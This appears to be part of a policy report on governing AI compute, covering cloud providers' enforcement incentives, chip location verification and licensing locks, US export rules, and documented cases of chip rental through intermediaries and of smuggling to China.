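Providers do enforce rules on access to finished models. *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, a September 2026 report from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a wave of blocked accounts among AWS and Microsoft customers in China who were using Anthropic's Claude. Some of the accounts were in Singapore and were reportedly exposed because they were active on a Sunday that was a working day in China, to make up for the Mid-Autumn holiday. A provider could look for the same pattern in the usage metadata of customers who rent chips.

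### Why a provider might not look

A provider has a strong financial reason to keep its largest customers. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Quartz (2026). If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it would lose this income until it found another customer. It might find one quickly while chips are scarce, but few companies could rent a cluster of that size.

A mistaken suspension can also do a lot of damage. Hale (2026) reports in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* that Railway, which hosts software for other developers, blamed Google Cloud for wrongly suspending its account and causing a major outage. A provider that makes this mistake too often will frighten its other customers.

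The legal risk is smaller, at least under AWS's standard terms. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or for services being unavailable, apart from any service credits it has promised. It caps most other damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A suspended customer may have to keep paying. Large AI developers can presumably negotiate better protection, so suspending them is probably a greater legal risk than suspending a small business.

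A provider has little to gain from looking for violations. AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for how they use its services and requires them to cover AWS's losses if a third party sues over that use. The US export rule of November 2026 gives overseas data centres a reason to find out where large customers are based, but does not require them to check whether a model is dangerous. Providers can also ignore questions from outsiders. The digital-rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about their human-rights commitments, and neither gave a substantive answer.

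### Making providers responsible

Heim and colleagues want to change these incentives by legally requiring providers to secure their customers' models, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Governments already impose similar duties on other companies, such as airlines, which have to check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board.

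In the simplest version, a provider would not supply enough chips for a training run above a certain threshold until the customer proved it had notified the government or obtained any necessary approval. The provider could slow or limit a job while the customer waited for a decision, and stop it if a regulator refused a licence. Its staff would check a document and would not have to judge whether a model was dangerous.

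AWS's contract would need little change. It already lets AWS suspend customers whose activity could expose it to liability, so a law that punished providers for hosting unapproved training runs would give AWS grounds to suspend the customers responsible. AWS can also change its policies at any time by posting a new version on its website. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety rules for AI development to their terms without waiting for a law. But a provider that did so alone might lose its biggest customers to a less demanding competitor.

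Providers also need a clear rule to enforce. In the United States, the 2023 executive order would have been a starting point, but it was revoked. In Europe, providers could begin by asking the largest developers for proof that they have given the European Commission the notice required by the AI Act.

The main danger is that providers would become too cautious. A provider that faced a heavy fine for missing a violation but owed almost nothing for suspending an innocent customer would have good reason to suspend anyone who looked suspicious. A well-designed law would therefore give customers a quick appeal, and should probably make a pause in service the normal first response. Heim and colleagues also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider could report what it found and leave the penalty to the authorities, or act on police intelligence that it could not have gathered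 itself.

Berger raises a related problem about the Unit 8200 case, in which a private company stopped part of a foreign state's surveillance programme on its own authority. He thinks companies may be a useful check when courts defer to security agencies, but wants them to publish clear policies on what they will refuse to support. He suggests that US lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions, but warns that this could lead to hasty restrictions on companies.

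A legal duty on providers could also encourage developers to buy their own chips. The seller could not switch these off after delivery unless the hardware had built-in remote control.

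## Can a chip still be watched after it has been sold?

A company that sells an AI chip can sometimes find out where the chip is after the sale, but it normally cannot see what the owner does with it or switch it off. Governments can attach conditions to a sale, and engineers can build controls into the hardware. Location checks are already in use on a small scale, but controls that would let a seller monitor or block use, much as a cloud provider can, are still mostly proposals.

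### What a seller knows after delivery

Suppose a chipmaker records the serial numbers of 2,000 accelerators and sells them to a company that installs them in its own building. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the owner wants replacements, the chipmaker will receive about 100 warranty claims a year, each with a serial number and a return address. Support calls can reveal more, because engineers often need logs to diagnose a fault, and logs may show how many machines work together. An owner who wants to avoid notice can write off the broken chips and not contact the chipmaker.

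Software updates don't help the seller much in monitoring a chip after the sale. AI chips need drivers, the programs that let an operating system use the chip, but anyone can download Nvidia's standard drivers for free and copy them to machines with no internet connection. Nvidia does enforce licences on some paid products, such as its virtual-GPU software, which divides one chip among several virtual machines and slows down if it cannot get a valid licence from a licence server. But a company training a large model uses whole chips and doesn't need this software.

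The seller's best threat is to refuse to supply more chips. This matters to a customer that plans to keep expanding, but hardly at all to a front company that wanted one large order. Either way, the customer keeps the chips it already has. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s would still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4.

A sales contract can also forbid resale, but it binds only the company that signed it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, even if the contract restricts resale. The chipmaker can sue its customer for breaking the contract, but it has no patent claim against whoever owns the chips next.

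All of these remedies weaken when chips pass through server manufacturers, distributors and resellers. The server manufacturer may handle warranty claims from its own spares, so the chipmaker never learns where the faulty chip was. An earlier seller may have left the resale terms out of its contract. A small reseller that loses its supply can close and start again under another name.

Export law still applies when a chip is moved after sale, but officials can enforce it only if they learn of the move, and they often don't. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

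### Approving the buyer in advance

Governments can keep some control over chips after a sale by making the sale conditional on how the buyer runs its data centre. Under the US validated end user programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended to data centres in 2024, the government vets the recipient once. Exporters can then ship to the approved site without a separate licence each time, as long as the site keeps to agreed security and reporting conditions and admits American inspectors.

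The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the programme into two tiers, one for companies from the United States and a short list of allies, and one for companies from most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists conditions that include checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, and FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The programme handled colocation sensibly by requiring the owner of the chips to apply, even if another firm owned the building and a third guarded it. Those other firms might also have to give written assurances.

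Approval gives the government some continuing leverage, because a data centre that loses it has to go back to waiting for individual licences. But this is the same threat a seller can make, and it works only on a buyer that wants more chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access repealed the two tiers along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, though presumably not the 2024 programme.

### The conditions on sales to China

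The January 2026 rule applies similar conditions to chip exports to China, a much less friendly destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer and faster B200 does not.

Several of the conditions protect American supply. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any US customer's order, and the total computing power of a product exported to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the total shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter declared. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States for testing before going to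 China.

Other conditions require the Chinese buyer to act somewhat like a regulated cloud provider. It has to describe its physical security and its KYC procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users, such as military bodies and companies on the Entity List. The exporter passes this information to the bureau, along with a list of every intended remote customer located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Nvidia would therefore learn the names of many of its customer's customers, which chip sellers rarely do.

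If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer and its tenants will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing its model for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do.

These promises would be hard to check. The list covers the customers a buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, but a cloud company signs up new ones all the time. The bureau says it will routinely confirm that exporters' certifications are accurate, but American officials can inspect a site in China only with Beijing's cooperation. If a buyer gives a military laboratory access, the United States can refuse the next licence, but the chips already in Shanghai will keep running.

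The rule also treats Chinese companies more favourably at home than abroad. A company in Shanghai can apply for H200s with some hope of success, but the bureau still presumes that it should refuse an application from the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. This seems backwards for oversight, since American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

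Controls built into the chip would rely less on the buyer's word. The most developed is location verification, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message.

A checking server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The round-trip time therefore sets a limit on the distance:

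**maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the checking server is across the strait in Singapore. The reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, so the signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in optical fibre, that puts the chip within 400 kilometres of the server. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in China. A cautious checker would allow for a radio link, which carries signals at the full speed of light, but that raises the limit to only 600 kilometres.

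The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Johor. A slow reply proves much less. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including one in Johor on a congested network. The server should then repeat the check several times and use the fastest reply. Checks from several servers narrow the chip's possible location to the area within range of all of them.

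Small delays limit the precision of the location estimate, because every tenth of a millisecond that the chip or the network spends on something else adds 10 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as estimating an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to roughly a third of a millisecond. According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, Tim Fist, a former engineer who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* with Heim, expected the method to identify the country. It is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but would be less reliable for a data centre in Hanoi, which is under 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

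Location checks also do not show who is using the chip, so they would not catch an owner in Johor who rented it to a company in Shenzhen.

### Meters and expiring licences

A seller would need a meter inside a chip to learn how much its owner uses it. The chip could count its arithmetic operations and keep the total in memory that the owner cannot alter. The owner would send in a signed reading every few months, and the signature would make a false number easy to spot.

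Such a reading would improve on a cloud provider's bill by counting operations instead of hours, which would remove the guesswork about utilisation. But separate totals from 20,000 chips would not show whether they had trained one large model or served millions of users. To tell the difference, the seller would also need a record of which chips had exchanged data, which a cloud provider gets from its own network.

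An expiring licence would also let the manufacturer stop a chip after selling it. The manufacturer would build the chip to run only with a licence file that the manufacturer had signed, and each file would permit a fixed number of operations. A licence for 3 × 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 90 days at 40% utilisation. After that, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner loaded a new file.

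Because the chip would count its own work, it would need neither an internet connection nor a trustworthy clock. The owner of an isolated data centre could carry in a new licence file on a memory stick. If the lock held, a smuggler would get at most one licence's worth of computing from a stolen chip. Refusing to renew a licence would still cut off a customer far more slowly than closing a cloud account, and a developer with a fresh licence could finish a three-month training run before it came up for renewal.

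No company appears to sell a leading AI accelerator with a lock of this kind, though chip tracking has progressed much further. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

### Nvidia's own software

Google may have been the first to track AI chips by location, but the chips were its own. Its parent company used a similar system to guard TPUs in its data centres against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. An owner that wants to know where its chips are has good reason to keep the system working.

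Nvidia has to get other owners to cooperate. In 2025 it released Fleet Intelligence, a free service for companies with many GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a way to see all of a company's GPUs in one place, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody has interfered with them. The tool estimates their location from server readings and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

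On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in US export audits. It gave no start date. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than half the number in the Colossus 1 cluster that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

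The requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies, or foreign businesses and universities that buy chips for their own use. The obvious way for Nvidia to enforce it is to stop supplying neoclouds that refuse to install the software, so it will probably work best on companies that hope to buy the next generation of chips. A buyer planning to smuggle its servers out of the country can install the software, receive its order and then disconnect the machines.

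### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Chips bought and kept in the United States would not need one.

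The Commerce Department would be able to choose among inspections of the building, statements by the company and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signed statement adds little to an ordinary sales contract, but a chip that reported its location whenever it came online would be hard to move unnoticed.

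Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects to the "periodic" audits in the committee's text, because an owner could prepare for them by moving chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is a good one, but the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its own rules without waiting for Congress to change the wording.

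In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. If the president signs the defence bill this month with the committee's deadline intact, the Commerce Department's deadline will fall around the end of 2027.

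### Would built-in controls work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

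The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It accuses the trade associations of setting an impossible test by demanding proof at global scale before the technology is deployed. Nvidia's decision in November to impose its own location software has considerably weakened the industry's case, but it does not strengthen the argument for meters and locks, which would have to withstand owners trying to defeat them.

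That owner would have years alone with the hardware, and owners have removed limits from Nvidia's chips before. In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how fast certain gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. By May 2022 miners had software that removed it from nearly all the affected cards, since a single software flaw was enough to unlock every card that shared it.

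Location checks are somewhat more robust because each chip has its own key. To make 1,000 smuggled chips appear to be in Johor, a smuggler would have to extract 1,000 keys and run them on other machines there, unless a design flaw exposed them all at once. Disconnecting the chips is much easier. The checking server would notice that 1,000 chips had stopped responding, which is a good reason to send an inspector, but the owner may have put them in storage or in a data centre with no outside connection. Disconnecting would stop the smuggler from using the chips only if they had a lock that disabled them when they missed their checks.

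A lock that lets a manufacturer disable a chip might let a hacker disable it too. Nvidia's chief security officer made this argument in August 2025 when he rejected kill switches. An attacker who blocked licence renewals could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories, and one who stole the signing key could issue licences to smugglers. The draft bill's sponsors appear to have accepted this argument. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the draft prohibited any feature that could weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process, and left performance limits and usage reporting for later study. A chip that only signs a random number gives attackers less to exploit, though any new code can contain mistakes.

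Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American company. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open-source software, so buyers can at least inspect the code before they install it.

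Companies that badly want the chips may not much mind Nvidia's tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced an extra layer of compliance, but that he would gladly install the tool if it helped get their orders approved.

The table compares what a seller or government can do under each arrangement. Meters and expiring licences are still proposals.

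| Arrangement | Whose identity it can check | What it can see afterwards | How it can stop the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | The first buyer, once | Warranty claims and support calls, if the owner makes any | Refuse support and further chips |
| Sale with conditions | The buyer and sometimes its declared remote customers | Reports, and inspections where the host country allows them | Withdraw approval or refuse the next licence; delivered chips keep running |
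| Sale with built-in controls | The chip itself, but not the person using it | Location to within about 20 miles at best; amount of use, if the chip has a meter | Not at all with location checks alone; within months with expiring licences |
| Rental | Each account holder, and its owners if the provider investigates | Chip-hours, network traffic and power use, continuously | Cut off access within minutes; the customer keeps any model it has copied out |

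## How can customers avoid the checks, and is renting easier to police than selling?

Customers can avoid the checks on rented chips by lying about who they are, or by renting from someone who is free to serve them. In the best-documented cases, Chinese customers mostly had no need to lie, because US law allowed the rental. Renting is still easier to police than selling, because a provider can cut off a forbidden customer whenever it discovers one, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for years. But before November 2026, renting gave Chinese companies legal access to computing power that the ban on sales was meant to deny them.

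### Deceiving a provider

A dishonest customer can set up a front company, use an intermediary, or split its work across several accounts or providers. All of these get harder as the job gets bigger.

A front company, like Larkfield in the earlier example, has genuine papers but has to explain where its money comes from. An intermediary is a real business that opens an account and passes the access on, so the provider checks the wrong party. The provider might notice logins from an unexpected country or work that doesn't fit the intermediary's business, but it is unlikely to look that closely at a small account.

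Splitting work across accounts hides a customer's total use but is much less useful for hiding one large training run. If the accounts are with one provider, its network records would show their machines working together. Links between different providers would usually be too slow for a single run, but a customer could still run separate projects with each, which only the list comparisons proposed by Egan and Heim would reveal.

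A customer who wants eight GPUs has a good chance of going unnoticed, but one who wants 30,000 has to negotiate a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars and is better off finding a provider that can serve it openly. Such providers are not hard to find. Most countries, including the United States, don't require cloud companies to verify their customers, as *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology points out.

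### Companies with no provider above them

A company that owns its cluster does not go through a cloud provider's checks. Outsiders can usually tell that a large cluster exists, because a seller supplied the chips and a power company supplies the electricity, which is more than 120 megawatts for 100,000 H100s with their servers. But neither supplier can tell what the owner is training.

When a cloud company trains models on its own chips, as Google does, there is no customer to screen. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered training by foreign customers, so Google would not have had to report its own training. Under know-your-customer rules, a start-up renting 5,000 chips could therefore face much closer scrutiny than a cloud company using 100,000 of its own.

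Governments can close this gap only with rules for developers, such as the notice that the EU's AI Act requires. An outside auditor could check a developer's reports by comparing the declared training runs with the company's chip inventory and electricity use. This would make a large undeclared run hard to hide, though it wouldn't show what a model can do.

### A university's $28,000 cloud account

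In August 2024 Reuters reported, based on public tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. The university got the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, for a project the tender did not specify, according to a Reuters report carried by Voice of America. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services while developing its own language model.

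The Taipei Times (2024) quoted Amazon as saying that AWS complied with all applicable US laws. That was probably true, because the law restricted sales of these chips but not rentals.

The university and Yunda knew who would use the chips. AWS knew how much computing the account used, but it is unclear whether AWS knew that a Chinese university was using it. US officials would have had no routine way to find out, since nobody had to tell them.

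A provider could have caught this by making the intermediary identify its customer. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required foreign resellers to do so, but it would not have required AWS to refuse the university. A compute threshold would not have flagged the account. Even at $2.50 per chip-hour, less than AWS charged at the time, $28,000 buys only 11,200 chip-hours. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about 1.6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the number used to train GPT-4.

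The university's account is therefore good evidence that providers could not reliably tell who their customers were, but poor evidence that China gained much computing power this way. However, Reuters could find only organisations that publish their tenders, which private companies normally don't do.

One of the other purchases did conflict with a company's rules. ThePrint reported that a state-backed centre for chip-design software said it had spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Anthropic replied that it does not allow users in China. The centre wanted a finished model rather than chips, but it had found the same weakness in the account checks.

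### Megaspeed's data centres

A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The newspaper noted that this was "not necessarily illegal", but could be if Megaspeed was acting on behalf of a Chinese company.

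Reuters later obtained records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the Reuters report as carried by AsiaOne, puts the contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and another a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power.

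The order works out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. If the 440 systems were such racks, they contained almost 32,000 chips, nearly 100 times the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The deposit also comes to about $3.45 million per system, so Apex may have put up roughly the full price of the machines it was going to rent. A customer who does that takes on much of a buyer's role, and it is hard to tell whether the cloud provider bought the chips for itself or on the customer's behalf. The difference matters because, since 2023, US rules have tried to stop companies from acquiring restricted chips for Chinese firms.

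Megaspeed knew that Apex was its customer, and Apex was not hard to trace. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its subsidiary Lazada lease. Nvidia knew Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to *How Jensen Huang fell* (Ahmad, 2026). But Reuters could not tell from the records who eventually used the computing power, whether Chinese companies accessed it remotely, or whether any hardware reached China.

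A basic ownership check would have linked Apex to Alibaba, but until November 2026 that link would not normally have stopped the rental. An investigator would have needed the financing documents to find out whether Megaspeed had bought the chips for Alibaba. Only inspections or location checks could show whether the machines had stayed where they were supposed to be.

### What officials have confirmed

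On 23 November 2026 the US government put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security said they posed a "significant risk" of involvement in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Exporters now need a licence to supply the seven companies with anything US export law covers, and the bureau will normally refuse. The listing is not a criminal conviction, as Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied diverting any chips.

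Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over server purchases and commercial declarations. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the investigation was still under way. He added that "we do not enforce America's export controls", though Singapore helps with American checks and investigates breaches of its own laws.

Customers can avoid checks by renting through shell companies or resellers, which hide who is using the chips. They can also split a large job across several accounts or providers so that no single provider sees all of it. Renting is probably still easier to police than selling, because the provider keeps the chips and can cut off a customer it becomes suspicious of. A seller has little control over a chip once it has been shipped. This advantage depends on the provider checking its customers properly and being willing to act on what it finds.

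Much of this remains unproven. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports of the relationship, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Reuters could not verify them either, or Alice Huang's alleged links to the Chinese government. China calls the accusations a smear. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

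*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that there was no evidence Huang had acted illegally. That assurance was about Huang and does not clear Megaspeed. Nvidia says independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him. It has also set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Congress is also investigating.

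US officials have therefore publicly confirmed a risk of diversion, but not that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

Megaspeed may also be able to avoid the listing by forming a new subsidiary, since the listing names seven companies and would not automatically cover another. A September 2025 rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the government suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

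### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only those it could find in records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

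The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the shipments would have contained roughly 450 chips, bringing the total to about 500. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it looked at only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated, largely from public reports, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show much more than that the trade is large.

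Court cases suggest that the true number is far above 500. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and attempting to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. Fortune (2026) describes another case, in which a New York marketing executive allegedly texted his business partner a draft pitch for new clients.

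Commercial checks on sold chips depend heavily on visits. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. But prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. A chip that cryptographically signed its replies to a server that checks its location would be much harder to fake.

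Government inspections are slow and few. Axelrod (2023), who then ran export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that a foreign government had 60 days to let American officials carry out a requested check, which is plenty of time to move a server. After that, the department could put the unchecked company on a warning list. A Bureau of Industry and Security enforcement official has also acknowledged that the bureau lacks the resources to monitor every export or investigate every possible violation.

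Some chips may have reached Chinese companies illegally without being smuggled. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, argues that American companies may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for more than a year without the required licences. It infers this from May 2026 guidance clarifying that such sales require a licence, but a clarification is weak evidence that anyone broke the rule.

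### Renting and smuggling compared

The table compares a restricted customer who rents chips with one who obtains smuggled chips.

| | Rented chips | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who could detect it | The provider, at any time during the rental | Customs officers and inspectors, if they look in the right place; the chipmaker, if its location software is running |
| Evidence left behind | Account, payment and network records | Shipping papers, often false, and chips missing from where they should be |
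| What a government can reverse | All future use, if the provider cooperates | Only the chips it can seize |
| What the customer keeps | Models it has copied out | The chips and the models |
| Largest documented examples | A $1.52 billion order from an Alibaba subsidiary, lawful or not | At least $160 million in exports and attempts in one guilty plea; $510 million alleged in another case |

Forbidden use looks easier to detect and reverse when chips are rented rather than sold, provided that the provider is honest. Detecting a forbidden tenant helps little if the provider wants the business, and a provider that owns its chips could also smuggle them. Megaspeed had bought its chips, so American officials worried both about who was using them and about whether they were all still there.

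A chip designer that keeps its chips in its own data centers and only rents out access to them largely removes the smuggling problem. There appear to be no public reports of smuggled TPUs from the years when Google didn't sell them, though a thief could in principle have stolen some.

### Is renting a safer outlet?

Supporters of renting chips to Chinese companies argue that the companies will get computing power somehow, and that it is better for them to use chips that someone else can switch off. Heim and Egan made a version of this argument in 2023. Tom's Hardware notes that strict controls can also encourage smuggling and push China to develop its own chips faster.

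The argument against renting is that it gives customers computing power that a ban would have denied them. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, warns that American clouds could be giving China the computing power it lacks. Cutting off a customer later takes back only part of what it gained, because it keeps the models it has trained.

Much of this disagreement is about how many chips the customer could have smuggled instead. A Chinese company that wants 10,000 chips, each with a useful life of five years, might be able to either rent all of them or smuggle 3,000. The smuggled chips would provide 15,000 chip-years of computing, and the rented ones would provide the same amount in 18 months. Renting is therefore safer only if the provider cuts the company off within 18 months. If the company could have smuggled all 10,000, renting would be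 safer even if the provider took four years to cut it off.

The available evidence suggests that renting added a lot of computing power rather than just replacing smuggled chips. If Apex's order was for 32,000 chips, it alone equaled almost a quarter of the think tank's median estimate for all smuggling to China in 2024, and Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as H100s. This comparison is rough because the chips ordered may not all have been delivered and the years differ. Smuggling also continued throughout the time renting was legal, which presumably would not have happened if renting were a full substitute.

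It is harder to know what Chinese companies would do if they could not rent. They have been able to buy H200s legally since the US relaxed its policy in January 2026, but Nvidia says the licences have not attracted much interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). These weak sales are poor evidence of how badly Chinese companies need computing power, because they may prefer to rent newer chips abroad and Beijing has discouraged them from buying Nvidia's chips.

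The speed of a cut-off also depends on the government, which has a poor record here. In October 2025, after the New York Times report, Senator Cotton's office published a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. The department put the company on the Entity List 13 months later. The listing restricted new supplies but did not switch off any chips that Megaspeed already had. A provider can end a rental in minutes, but a 13-month delay before it does so would use up most of the advantage in the 18-month example above.

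The customers who worry governments most are also the least likely to rent. A military laboratory has good reason not to run secret work on a foreign company's machines, and may prefer a few smuggled chips in its own building to thousands of rented ones in Malaysia. Most of the institutions in the C4ADS procurement records had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, and they bought physical chips in small numbers. Letting them rent would probably not have stopped those purchases. A ban on renting would mainly affect commercial developers that need far more computing power than they could easily smuggle.

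## Does monitoring rented chips cost customers their privacy?

To catch a customer who hides behind a front company, a provider has to look into who owns its customers and how they use its chips, and honest customers face the same scrutiny. How much privacy they lose depends on what the provider examines. Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers, so a rule that relies on this count would reduce privacy very little. Identity checks on every small account would reduce it more. A rule that made providers read encrypted training jobs would be the most intrusive, and might well be unconstitutional in the United States.

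### What customers want to keep private

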